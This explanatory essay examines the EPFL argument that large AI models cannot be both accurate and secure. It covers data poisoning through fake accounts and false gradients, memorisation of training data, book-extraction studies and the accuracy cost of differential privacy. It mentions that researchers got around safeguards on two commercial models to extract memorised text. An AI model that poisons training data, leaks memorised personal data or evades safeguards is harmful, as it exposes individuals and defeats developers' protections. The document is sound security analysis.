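# Arguments from EPFL researchers that large AI models cannot be made safe

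## Who makes the argument and what it claims

In September 2022 seven computer scientists, five of them at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, argued that the largest AI models cannot be both highly accurate and secure. These models have billions of adjustable numbers or more, and developers train them on massive and mostly unvetted data. Their paper, *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), addresses two dangers. One is data poisoning, in which someone adds misleading items to the training data to change what a model learns. The other is the leak of private information from the training data. A revised version appeared in May 2023 as *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*.

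"SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security. The paper's two numbered theorems adapt earlier results, and the authors' contribution is mostly to connect such theorems to how companies build models. They intend the argument to apply to recommendation systems as well as chatbots. Recommendation systems learn from likes, shares and viewing times, which the authors consider at least as worrying as text.

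### How a model learns from data

A large AI model is essentially a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's dimension, d, and the researchers take a trillion as the order of magnitude for the largest models of 2022. A language model of this kind receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. It is trained on pairs, each made up of a context and the word that actually followed it.

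Training needs a way of scoring mistakes. The loss is a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from the words in the data. Suppose that N people have contributed data, and write θ for the whole list of parameters. Each person's data then give a loss of their own, L₁(θ) for the first person and so on, and the developer looks for the θ that makes the total as small as possible:

Loss(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_N(θ) + R(θ)

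The last term, R, is a penalty on the parameters that developers add to keep the fit stable. It matters little here.

Nobody can solve directly for the best values of a trillion parameters, θ, so the developer starts with initial values and improves them in small steps. At each step, the developer computes a gradient from each person's data. This is a list of d numbers, one per parameter, that shows how changing that parameter would affect the fit to those data. The developer averages the gradients, moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction, because gradients point toward a worse fit, and repeats.

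A simple example has one parameter, θ, and three people, whose data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9. Each person's loss is the squared distance between θ and their number, so their gradient is twice the difference. At θ = 0, the three gradients are −4, −8 and −18, and their average is −10. If the developer subtracts a tenth of that average from θ, θ becomes 1. The gradients are then −2, −6 and −16, their average is −8, and the next step moves θ to 1.8. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, and θ settles at 5, the mean of the three numbers.

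Training, at least in this case, is averaging, and any contributor to an ordinary average can move it to whatever value they like. If the person with the 9 wants the model to settle at 100, they can report 294 instead, since 2, 4 and 294 have a mean of 100. A sensible developer would notice the 294 and discard it. The original 9 is harder to judge, because it might come from an attacker or from an honest person with unusual data. Discarding it lowers the answer to 3, which is wrong if the person was honest, and keeping it gives 5, which is wrong if they were not. Most of the EPFL argument builds on this difficulty.

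### Why specialists in distributed computing took it up

Distributed computing is the study of systems in which many machines must work together even though some may break down or fall under an attacker's control. In a well-known story in the field, generals must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Researchers take the word "Byzantine" from this story to describe a participant who may behave in any way, including maliciously. El-Mhamdi discussed the problem in *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning*, an episode of a Future of Life Institute podcast on AI alignment, with YouTube, Facebook and Google as examples of modern networks to which it applies.

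Machine learning became a subject for distributed computing once training a model took more than one computer. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, a set of slides from his doctoral years at EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory, El Mhamdi listed three respects in which learning is distributed. Training uses many machines, and he cited the 16,000 computers that a 2012 experiment used to identify a cat. The data come from 3.9 billion internet users. The model stores what it has learned across many artificial neurons. In *Robust Distributed Learning and Robust Learning Machines (Research Statement)*, El Mhamdi (2019) argued that learning will stay distributed because useful data rarely sit in one place, which gives learners a strong incentive to pool them.

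*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) studied the security of distributed training, where the attacker was a machine that sends false gradients to the others. The 2022 paper applies the same mathematics to people instead of machines, with a fake account that fills a forum with propaganda taking the role of the hijacked computer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone, though the figure in the headline of the news report they cite is 5.4 billion.

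Applying the argument to people instead of machines raises a difficulty. A hijacked computer can send any list of numbers, whereas a troll can only write text, from which the developer's software computes a gradient. The researchers have proved only for simpler models that text can have every effect a false gradient can.

### The authors and the two versions

The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order does not indicate who did what. Sadegh Farhadkhani, Rachid Guerraoui, Nirupam Gupta, Rafael Pinot and John Stephan listed EPFL as their affiliation, where Guerraoui leads the Distributed Computing Laboratory. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, who had written his doctoral thesis at EPFL, listed École Polytechnique, near Paris. According to his Polytechnique Insights profile, *El Mahdi El Mhamdi*, he is an assistant professor at École Polytechnique and a research scientist at Google. Lê Nguyên Hoang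 listed the Tournesol association, which collects human judgments of online videos. According to his Polytechnique Insights profile, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, he is Tournesol's co-founder and president, worked earlier on AI security at MIT and EPFL, and runs a popular science channel on YouTube. He and El-Mhamdi had already written a book together, *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019), on making AI robustly beneficial.

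The revision also lists an affiliation with Calicarpa, a company working on information security and machine learning. According to Swiss Cyber Storm's *Dr. Sébastien Rouault*, Rouault co-founded it in 2023 after a doctorate at EPFL on the security of machine learning. Some of the authors therefore have a stake in the remedies, since the paper recommends building databases of human judgments and cites Tournesol as an example. This is a reason to examine the recommendations more closely, but it doesn't affect the theorems, which anyone can check.

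Between the two versions OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the changes reflect it.

| | September 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models* | *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* |
| Name for the models | Foundation models | Large AI models, or LAIMs |
| Conversational products discussed | Siri, Alexa, OK Google, Xiaoice | The same, plus ChatGPT, New Bing and Google Bard |
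| Demand on regulators | Heavier restrictions, and audits before large-scale release, as for drugs and vaccines | Presume that a model breaks the law until an independent agency has certified it |
| Large-scale activities under the proposed moratorium | Development, deployment and commercialisation | Deployment and commercialisation |
| Footnote about Google's approval system | Yes | Yes |

The 2022 abstract can mislead readers about how the two versions differ. It ends with a fairly mild request to slow down the race for ever larger models, but the last page of the text also calls for a moratorium, which is broader than the later one because it covers development. The revision is harsher about regulators' leniency and softer in some other places. A heading that called the classical Byzantine model "flawed" now calls it "not sufficient", and facts about smart keyboards that were "unknown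 to nearly all users" are now "probably unknown". These small edits tighten the text, so the revision isn't simply an angrier version of the original.

### The dispute with Google

The fullest account of El-Mhamdi's quarrel with Google is an April 2023 New York Times article, available from Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. According to the article, in January 2022 Google refused to let El-Mhamdi, a part-time employee and university professor, publish a critical paper in which he used theorems to warn that the biggest models are more vulnerable to attack and pose unusual privacy risks. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes. El-Mhamdi refused to make them and released the paper through École Polytechnique. He resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship" among his reasons, and said that the risks of modern AI "highly exceeded"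 its benefits. The reporters add that a later executive presentation at Google contained a similar warning about privacy.

They do not name the paper, but the description fits, and a footnote in both versions confirms it. In the footnote, the authors complain that "this very paper has long been stalled by Google's approval system" because of one author's second affiliation. A single part-time post could have that effect because the system was so broad. In 2020 Google blocked a paper on the dangers of large language models by its own ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Jeff Dean, the director of Google AI, purportedly sent staff an email about that affair. The blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science concluded from the email that every paper with a Google co-author seemed to need internal review before release.

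The footnote and the call for a moratorium were both public in September 2022, and El-Mhamdi did not resign until the following year. These dates count against some online commentary, which claims that Google tried to censor the work and that the 2023 revision restored what the authors had wanted to write. El-Mhamdi is also the only one of the seven authors whom the reporting connects with Google, and the other six did not need the company's permission.

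It is hard to judge how bad the original interference was, because the Times reporters don't specify the changes that the reviewers wanted, and the only reply they print from Google is a general one about sharing AI advances responsibly. The reviewers may have objected to the tone, the conclusions, or a technical claim they thought went too far. Other cases make tone a plausible guess. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters in 2020 that a draft paper on recommendation systems had warned of "political polarization", but the published version instead said that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The EPFL authors cite that report when they ask scientists and journalists to pay more attention to conflicts of interest, but their argument doesn't depend on what happened at Google.

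### The argument, premise by premise

The authors do not number their premises, but the text divides naturally into six.

1. A highly accurate large model needs more data than trustworthy sources can supply, so its developers have to use data from huge numbers of unvetted people.
2. It also needs a very high dimension, and it has to memorise: to store particular training items, so that they can influence or appear in its output.
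3. Honest people's data, and so the gradients that developers compute from them, differ greatly from one person to the next. The technical word for this is heterogeneity.
4. Training a model securely is at least as hard as averaging securely, that is, as estimating the mean of honest people's lists of numbers when some of the lists are malicious, or when the result must not give away anybody's list.
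5. Every method of secure averaging has a worst-case error that it cannot get below, and this floor rises with heterogeneity and with dimension.
6. Repairs that developers apply to a finished model, such as testing, further training on better data, or hidden instructions, carry no guarantee.

If all six hold, a model of this kind cannot have both high accuracy and a strong guarantee of security.

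The claims rest on different kinds of support. Those about data and memorisation generalise from what worked best up to 2022, along with some theory, so the authors write only that high accuracy "seems to require" both. Later models could prove these claims wrong. The claim about repairs is a judgment about the state of the art, which the authors repeatedly qualify with "as of today" or "currently", so a new method with a proof behind it would be enough to overturn it.

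The researchers use everyday experience to argue that people's data is heterogeneous. Asked to complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is", some people will write Roger Federer and others Novak Djokovic or Rafael Nadal, and more data will not make them agree. The researchers call this fundamental heterogeneity. They add empirical heterogeneity, which arises because each person's sample is small. Someone who types 300 words a day for ten years produces about a million context-and-word pairs, a millionth of the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model, and a sample that small may represent even its own writer badly.

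The argument depends heavily on this premise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that "data heterogeneity is the killer", and they cite proofs that secure learning is possible without it. If all honest people drew their data from one common source, and each could supply as much as the developer wanted, known algorithms would resist poisoning as long as honest people were in the majority. In the three-person example, if the honest numbers had been 4.9, 5 and 5.1, the developer could have discarded anything far from 5 and lost almost nothing. A tennis example cannot show how far real people's data diverge in the ways that matter for training.

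The paper links training to averaging. When the loss is squared distance, the solution to the training problem is the mean, which for 2, 4 and 9 is 5. A method that could solve every training problem securely could therefore also average securely. Averaging has an error floor, so no such method exists. This leaves a gap in the argument, because companies only need a method that works for text and for the transformer, the design used in today's language models. The step from averages to chatbots rests largely on a footnote. It acknowledges that specific models may escape the limit, for instance by learning nothing at all, but says there seems to be no clear reason why transformers would be a drastic exception.

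The authors also use "accuracy" in two senses. They mean performance on language tasks when they write that accuracy demands more data and more parameters, but the theorems behind their claim that security reduces accuracy concern the distance between the average that a method computes and the true average of the honest participants. A model could in principle be some way from the honest average and still answer questions well. The argument needs the two kinds of accuracy to go together at least roughly, and the authors give reasons to expect this but don't prove it.

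The last premise, the error floor, is the only one that consists of theorems. One theorem covers privacy and the other covers poisoning. Both are proofs about averages and do not involve language models.

### What "impossible" means

The title can be read in at least three ways, and people who disagree about the paper may well be reading it differently. The most modest reading is that nobody can give a highly accurate large model a security guarantee, meaning a proof that no attack within a stated class can do more than a stated amount of harm. A bolder reading is that some attack will always succeed against such a model. The boldest is a prediction that models already on the market will suffer or cause harm through poisoning and leaks.

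These claims are very different. A model with no proof of safety may still withstand every attack it faces. Even if an attacker could break it, years may pass before anyone tries.

The form of the theorems supports the modest reading. They establish that for any method of averaging, there is some set of inputs on which the error is at least a certain size. This rules out a guarantee of smaller error on all inputs. It leaves open whether text on the real web resembles the bad inputs, and whether an attacker would have the knowledge and resources to produce them. The researchers' most careful wording, in the abstract, also fits this reading. They write that the known limits "suggest" an incompatibility and that they "constitute a compelling case against the possibility" of a secure, private and highly accurate model. People use "compelling case" to describe strong evidence, and the researchers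 would have written "we prove" if they had a theorem about language models.

Elsewhere, El-Mhamdi and colleagues make much stronger claims. In the conclusion of both versions they state flatly that these models "are bound to be dangerous", and in the 2022 introduction they predict that models will become easier to manipulate as they become more impressive. These claims belong to the boldest reading, and the theorems cannot establish them. The claims also require evidence that attackers with the motive and the means exist, that real attacks on real models work, and that people get hurt as a result. The researchers describe scenarios for smart keyboards, chatbots and recommendation systems, some supported by documented incidents, but scenarios are weaker evidence than measurements.

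A developer might accept the modest reading in full and still be unconcerned, since plenty of useful software has no proof of security. The paper responds, most clearly in its 2023 version, that developers should bear the burden of proof, as it says they do in mature industries such as aircraft, medicines, food and cars. If one accepts this, the absence of a guarantee is already a reason to hold back, even if nobody has shown that an attack will succeed. Otherwise, the modest reading has little practical consequence. Part of the disagreement over the paper is therefore about who should bear the burden of proof, which is not a mathematical question.

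The word "safety" in the revised title may also be misread, because much of the public debate on AI safety is about alignment, the effort to keep models from pursuing goals their makers never intended. The EPFL argument does not depend on models having goals. A model without any could still repeat a planted falsehood or a stranger's home address. Training on clean data might not prevent unwanted goals either, so a person can worry about one of these problems without worrying about the other.

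The paper discusses alignment as a possible fix in one short subsection. The authors suggest that an aligned model might learn which messages violate people's privacy and label the training texts accordingly, producing a cleaned dataset for its successors. They then object that no reliable solution to alignment exists, and that what is most lacking may be a large and secure database of human judgments. Ratings collected to teach a model what is desirable are also data from strangers who disagree with one another, and fake accounts can poison them as they can poison text. Hoang's project, Tournesol, tries to collect such judgments while limiting the influence of fake accounts.

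## Do accurate models have to memorise data from strangers?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues begin by comparing how much text someone might have checked with how much ordinary people write on their devices. They take English Wikipedia to have about 4 billion words, and assume there are about 100 million books of 100,000 words each. They then imagine a billion people who each write 300 words a day, about a page, for ten years.

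| Source of text | Words | Multiple of English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 4 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| All books | 10¹³ | 2,500 |
| A billion people over a decade | 10¹⁵ | 250,000 |

The researchers put the last multiple at a million, which is four times what their own figures give, but the difference doesn't affect their argument. They don't trust most books either, because many contain propaganda or outdated medicine. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, for example, once listed homosexuality as a mental illness. By their account, the training data of PaLM, Google's 2022 large language model, was 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia.

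These figures show that strangers' text is plentiful, but they don't establish that a model needs it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. That is roughly 11 trillion words, close to the estimate for all books and about 1% of the estimate for a billion people. A complete digital library would therefore be about large enough to train such a model. No developer has the rights to one, and nobody has vetted it, so the premise describes what developers can get more than what is possible in principle. The premise is stronger for recommendation systems and targeted advertising, where the researchers see no substitute for data from users.

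Leading developers still train on data from the web. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, describe scraping as a common way to collect training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies defending copyright suits say training on copyrighted material is necessary for competitive models, a claim that helps their defence.

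It is harder to find out how much of the data is raw web text. EU law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that even the published summaries took a lot of manual searching to find. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google gave only very brief descriptions of the data behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Outsiders can't produce a breakdown like PaLM's for these models.

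### Why a learner may have to store rare items

A mathematical theory supports the second premise, that accurate models memorise. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) starts from the observation that most kinds of data have a long tail, meaning many categories that each appear very rarely.

Suppose that a model learns from 1,000 sentences, each naming the mayor of some place, and that people later ask about places as often as the sentences mention them. Knowing one mayor's name doesn't help the model guess another's. A few big cities account for 80% of the sentences. A hundred towns share another 10%, so each town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the subject of any given sentence. Ten thousand villages share the last 10%, so each village has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

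On average, about 37 of the towns and 99 of the villages will appear exactly once in the data. Remembering a town's mayor is useful because one later question in 1,000 will be about that town, whereas a village's mayor will hardly ever come up again. But nothing in the sentences distinguishes a town from a village, so the model cannot store only the 37 useful names. If it discards all 136, it loses about 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, nearly all of it on the towns. To avoid that loss, it has to store all 136, even though most are close to useless.

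Feldman's theorem generalises this. In its simplest form it reads:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (number of items seen once that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of an item, given that it appeared once in the data. In the example it is 3.8% divided by 136, or about 0.028%. The full theorem has similar terms for items that appear twice, three times and so on. Feldman also works out a case in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. With 50,000 possible items and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are items that appear only once. In this case, the error of a learner that fits the data badly is about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner. The best learner's error would be about 15% if there were ten equally common answers to choose from.

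The argument so far is about memorising answers. Feldman counts an answer as memorised if the model gets it right after training on the example that contains it, and probably wouldn't otherwise. In the case above, the model has to remember the mayor's name, but it could forget the rest of the sentence.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) showed in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks an accurate model has to memorise irrelevant details of its training data. In one of their tasks, each example is a long list of yes-or-no features. A few features are the same for every member of a category, and the others are random. A single example doesn't reveal which features matter, so a learner that has seen only one member of a category has to keep nearly all of them. For tasks of this type, and for a simplified version of predicting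 the next symbol in a text, they proved that any learner close to the best possible accuracy must retain a constant fraction of all the information in its data. Most of that information is irrelevant to the task. The learner must store unique examples from small groups, which are also the most likely to be sensitive.

Both results require data with a long tail, in which the rare items are hard to predict from the others. Without the towns, a model that discarded every name it had seen just once would lose only about 0.1 points. The theorems also compare a learner with the best possible one, so a developer who will accept lower accuracy can store less. Brown and colleagues also assume that the groups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language. Their theorems don't establish that an attacker could extract the stored information. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine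 Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), calls it unclear whether such results apply to more typical datasets. Later experiments with images provide some support. Feldman reports that when he and Chiyuan Zhang removed memorised pictures from the training data, accuracy fell significantly.

More data can reduce the need to memorise. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how much a learner must store about a group when it has several examples from that group. The amount depends heavily on the type of data. With ten examples of a million features each, it is roughly 100,000 bits in one of their idealised problems and about one bit in another, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They conclude that in the first problem, more data is the only way to memorise less without losing accuracy.

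The EPFL paper's first two premises are in some tension, because collecting more text from strangers makes it less necessary to store any particular stranger's text. Some storage is still needed, though, because a larger sample from a long-tailed distribution also includes new items that appear only once.

### How much current models memorise

Morris and colleagues measured how much language models can memorise by training small ones, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences. Random data contain no patterns, so a model that predicts them well must have memorised them. However much data the models received, they stored no more than about 3.6 bits per parameter.

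Other measurements are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for models trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers attach to an existing model. Its highest reading for one model is 2 bits per parameter, as a lower bound. The figure depends on the architecture, the data and the length of training, so 3.6 is better read as a rough upper estimate than as a constant.

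Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters could store only about 3.6 gigabytes. Its training text took up about 7 terabytes, some 2,000 times as much, so the model cannot contain most of it. But at the same rate a trillion-parameter model could store 450 gigabytes, far more than the roughly 24 gigabytes needed for the 4 billion words of English Wikipedia. A low average also does not protect a person whose home address is among the few things a model stored.

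Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. For passages throughout each book, they calculated the probability that a model would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly, and counted 0.1% or more as extraction. Even 0.1% requires accurate prediction, since a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would have only a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely.

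Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test on four commercial models in August and September 2025, mostly with books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. They recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the percentages cannot be used to rank them. Across the eleven copyrighted books tested, most experiments recovered 10% or less.

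These results show that large models can store long texts, but they are weak evidence for Feldman's theory. The theory is about items that appear once in the training data, whereas the Harry Potter novel has probably appeared many times, because people have quoted and copied it all over the web. Cooper and colleagues write that researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

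Feldman and colleagues cite an estimate that relates more directly to the privacy worry. Nasr and co-authors calculated that an attacker could extract at least 0.852% of the training data of the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, and the extracted text included personal addresses. The data that an attacker can extract may also differ from what a model outputs in normal use, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) proposes a separate measure of the tendency to leak training data in normal use.

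### Ways to depend less on strangers' text

The best evidence against the second premise comes from Morris and colleagues, who trained models on web text after removing every repeated passage. As the dataset grew, the models completed fewer training passages. With enough data, they completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so the passages that could still be extracted were ones the models could predict without memorising them.

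This is encouraging, but the experiment used short passages and models far smaller than commercial ones, and thorough deduplication is difficult. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), models can also memorise text by combining passages that only partly overlap, which a search for exact copies would miss. The finding is also compatible with Feldman's theorem that forgetting rare items makes a model less accurate, because a model with too little capacity for its data may forget them and lose that accuracy.

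Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured something close to this while testing another objection, that small models keep catching up with older large ones. On some standard tests, a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion. Li, who works at Pine AI, wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested models of known size on them. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

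Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual knowledge had become more compact as fast as other abilities. Li's explanation is that models can compress reasoning but not arbitrary facts. For example, storing the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits if it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, however well the model is trained.

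The same distinction limits what developers can gain by training on checkable tasks, such as mathematics and programming, where software can verify the answer without relying on strangers' opinions. Such training improves reasoning but doesn't supply missing facts. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Reasoning added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure questions.

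Whether an accurate model has to memorise depends on what it needs to be accurate about. A model for writing proofs or programs probably needs far less stored text than one that must give the opening date of a provincial museum. The second model could also look the date up, and Li cites research in which looking facts up worked where the model's own memory failed. The EPFL authors do not distinguish between these kinds of accuracy, and their second premise is much more convincing for obscure facts than for reasoning.

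Licensed and curated collections are another possible reply to the first premise. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assert that restricting models to high-quality datasets would greatly harm performance, but they do not measure the harm. By their own figures, books contain enough words, so the difficulty is in obtaining and checking the text. A licence settles who may use a text, but the text may still be false or contain someone's private details. Licensed text can also still come from strangers, as when a forum sells its archive to a developer.

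The EDPB advises developers to consider synthetic data, which a model or other software generates, before they collect personal data, and to replace some or all of the real data with it where feasible. This could keep addresses and phone numbers out of training. But if a language model writes the synthetic text, that model usually learned from the web, so training still depends on strangers' data, though indirectly and perhaps with better filtering. The synthetic text will also lack obscure facts that the model never stored, and may well repeat falsehoods that it learned.

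### Does conversation need ten trillion parameters?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue by analogy with the brain that models need to be large. They credit Alan Turing with observing that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. They reason that if only 1% of these are essential for human-level conversation, a model would still need 10¹³ (ten trillion) parameters.

Turing's own view was nearly the opposite. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and favoured the low end. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ to do well at the imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human in written conversation. That is half the capacity he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

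Models with far fewer than ten trillion parameters have since played the game well. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 participants play it in five-minute rounds. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine, then decided which was the person. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, won 56% of its rounds when told to imitate a particular kind of young person, and 38% without that instruction. GPT-4.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, won 73% with the instruction.

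Five minutes is a lenient test of human-level conversation. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook the model, GPT-4, for a human. However, GPT-4 is an older model.

The estimate also rests on a confusion between parameters and bits. El-Mhamdi and colleagues appeal to Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that can do a task. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, so 10¹³ bits would fit into about 600 billion parameters. That is not far above the size of Llama 3.1 405B, though that model's success doesn't show that a smaller one would fail. If 10¹³ is instead a number of parameters, it is too high for many capable models. The largest open model in Li's study has 1.6 trillion parameters. Li roughly estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion,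 so the largest commercial models might reach 10 trillion.

Correcting the estimate only somewhat weakens the EPFL argument, which requires models to be large compared with the data one person can supply. The paper's formula gives the typical distance between a gradient computed from m of a person's examples and that person's true average gradient. Random variation alone makes this distance σ√(d/m), where σ is the spread in each coordinate and d is the number of parameters. For someone who has typed a million words, the distance is about 3,200σ with ten trillion parameters and still about 640σ with 405 billion.

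## Privacy and the accuracy it costs

Differential privacy is the leading mathematical protection against leaks of memorised training data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a large model cannot be both differentially private and highly accurate. They rely on a theorem about averages, so their argument depends on how much accuracy a developer loses by averaging people's gradients privately.

### What differential privacy guarantees

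Suppose that a developer trains a model on everyone's data, then trains it again after removing everything that one person contributed. If nobody can tell the two models apart, neither can reveal much that only that person's data contained. Training involves random choices, so the definition compares probabilities. A training method A has (ε, δ) user-level differential privacy if, for every dataset D, every person n in it and every set X of possible models,

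P[A(D) is in X] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D without n) is in X] + δ

The usual definition also requires the inequality to hold with the two datasets swapped.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1, the data can make a result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 2, the limit is a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a result that had a 1% chance without the person's data could have a 7.4% chance with it. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare failures. A method that published each person's file with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

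"User-level" means the guarantee covers everything a person contributed. Weaker versions use the same formula but cover only a single document, passage or word.

### Why the noise grows with dimension

The standard way to get this guarantee is to add random noise to the average. In a hypothetical survey, 1,000 people answer 10,000 questions with +1 for yes or −1 for no, and a researcher publishes the average answer to each question. An attacker knows Alice's answers and everyone else's, and wants to find out whether Alice took part.

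Alice shifts each average by only about 0.001. If the researcher adds noise of about 0.03 to each average, no single average reveals her. But the attacker can add up the shifts toward her answers across all 10,000 questions. The shifts total about 10, while the noise partly cancels out and totals only about 3. To hide Alice, the researcher needs noise of about 0.1 on each average. With a hundred times as many questions, each average would need ten times as much noise.

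Kattis and Nikolov (2016), in *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy from Gaussian Width*, started from a known result about yes-or-no data like these and extended it to other kinds of vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt their work as Theorem 1. It covers any private method of averaging N people's vectors, where each vector has d coordinates and a length of at most Δ. For every such method, there are some data on which

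expected squared error ≥ c × σ(ε, δ) × d × Δ² / (N² × (log 2d)⁴)

The squared error is the squared distance between the method's answer and the true average, c is a constant, and σ is a function that doesn't increase as the privacy requirement loosens.

The EPFL version leaves out some conditions. A method that ignores the data and always outputs zero is perfectly private, and its error never exceeds Δ. The floor on the error therefore cannot keep rising as N shrinks, and Kattis and Nikolov state their result only for small errors. They need the logarithm only for irregularly shaped sets of vectors, and they prove the same floor without it when people's vectors can point in any direction.

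### Does accuracy need more people than parameters?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow as √d, as it does when each coordinate has a typical size of 1. Ignoring the logarithm, the floor on the error is then d²/N². They conclude that accuracy requires "d ≪ N", meaning far fewer parameters than people. No developer could meet that condition with d in the trillions.

Take a trillion parameters (d = 10¹²), a billion people (N = 10⁹) and Δ = √d = 10⁶. Leaving out c and σ, the formula gives:

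| | Without the logarithm | With the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on the squared error | 1,000,000 | About 1.6 |
| The same, relative to Δ² | 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Distance from the true average, relative to Δ | 0.1% | About 0.0001% |

A squared error of a million, spread over a trillion coordinates, is an error of only about 0.001 in each, when the coordinates themselves have a typical size of 1. The condition d ≪ N comes from requiring a total squared error well below 1, which would mean getting every coordinate right to better than a millionth, far more precision than ordinary training needs.

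If the error only has to be small relative to Δ, the number of people must be much larger than √d, which is a million here. A billion people is a thousand times that. Kattis and Nikolov's formula uses this relative error, and the number of people needed grows as √d divided by it. Their theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that an accurate private model needs more people than parameters.

Privacy can still greatly reduce accuracy. The 0.1% figure leaves out constant factors, and adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise by Kattis and Nikolov's method, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, gives an error of about 0.7% of Δ. Δ is the length of the longest vector a person may contribute, and the average can be far shorter because different people's gradients partly cancel. If the average is only 1% as long as Δ, the error is about 70% as large as the average itself.

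This argument supports the EPFL position better than the comparison of d with N does, because it shows why heterogeneity matters. The noise must be large enough to hide the longest individual gradient. That noise is relatively small when people's data are alike, because their gradients reinforce each other, but differing data produce a shorter average gradient that is harder to recover from the noise.

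### Training with clipping and noise

The usual method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it picks a random batch of examples and computes a gradient from each one. It then clips the gradients, shortening any that are longer than a chosen limit, C, and averages the results. Finally, it adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the average and updates the parameters.

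Clipping lets the developer choose Δ, which no longer has to grow with the model. This is another reason to measure the error relative to Δ, since shrinking all the vectors can make the absolute error tiny. Dimension still matters because noise goes into every coordinate. According to *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026), the length of the noise vector grows as σC√d, where σ is now the noise multiplier, which the developer sets. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the length to σC√d/B, so large batches help a great deal.

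*VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on Google's billion-parameter language model of the same name, lists a noise multiplier of 0.614 and batches of about 518,000 examples. The noise at each step was therefore about 4% as long as C. With batches of 1,000 and the same multiplier, it would have been about 19 times as long as C.

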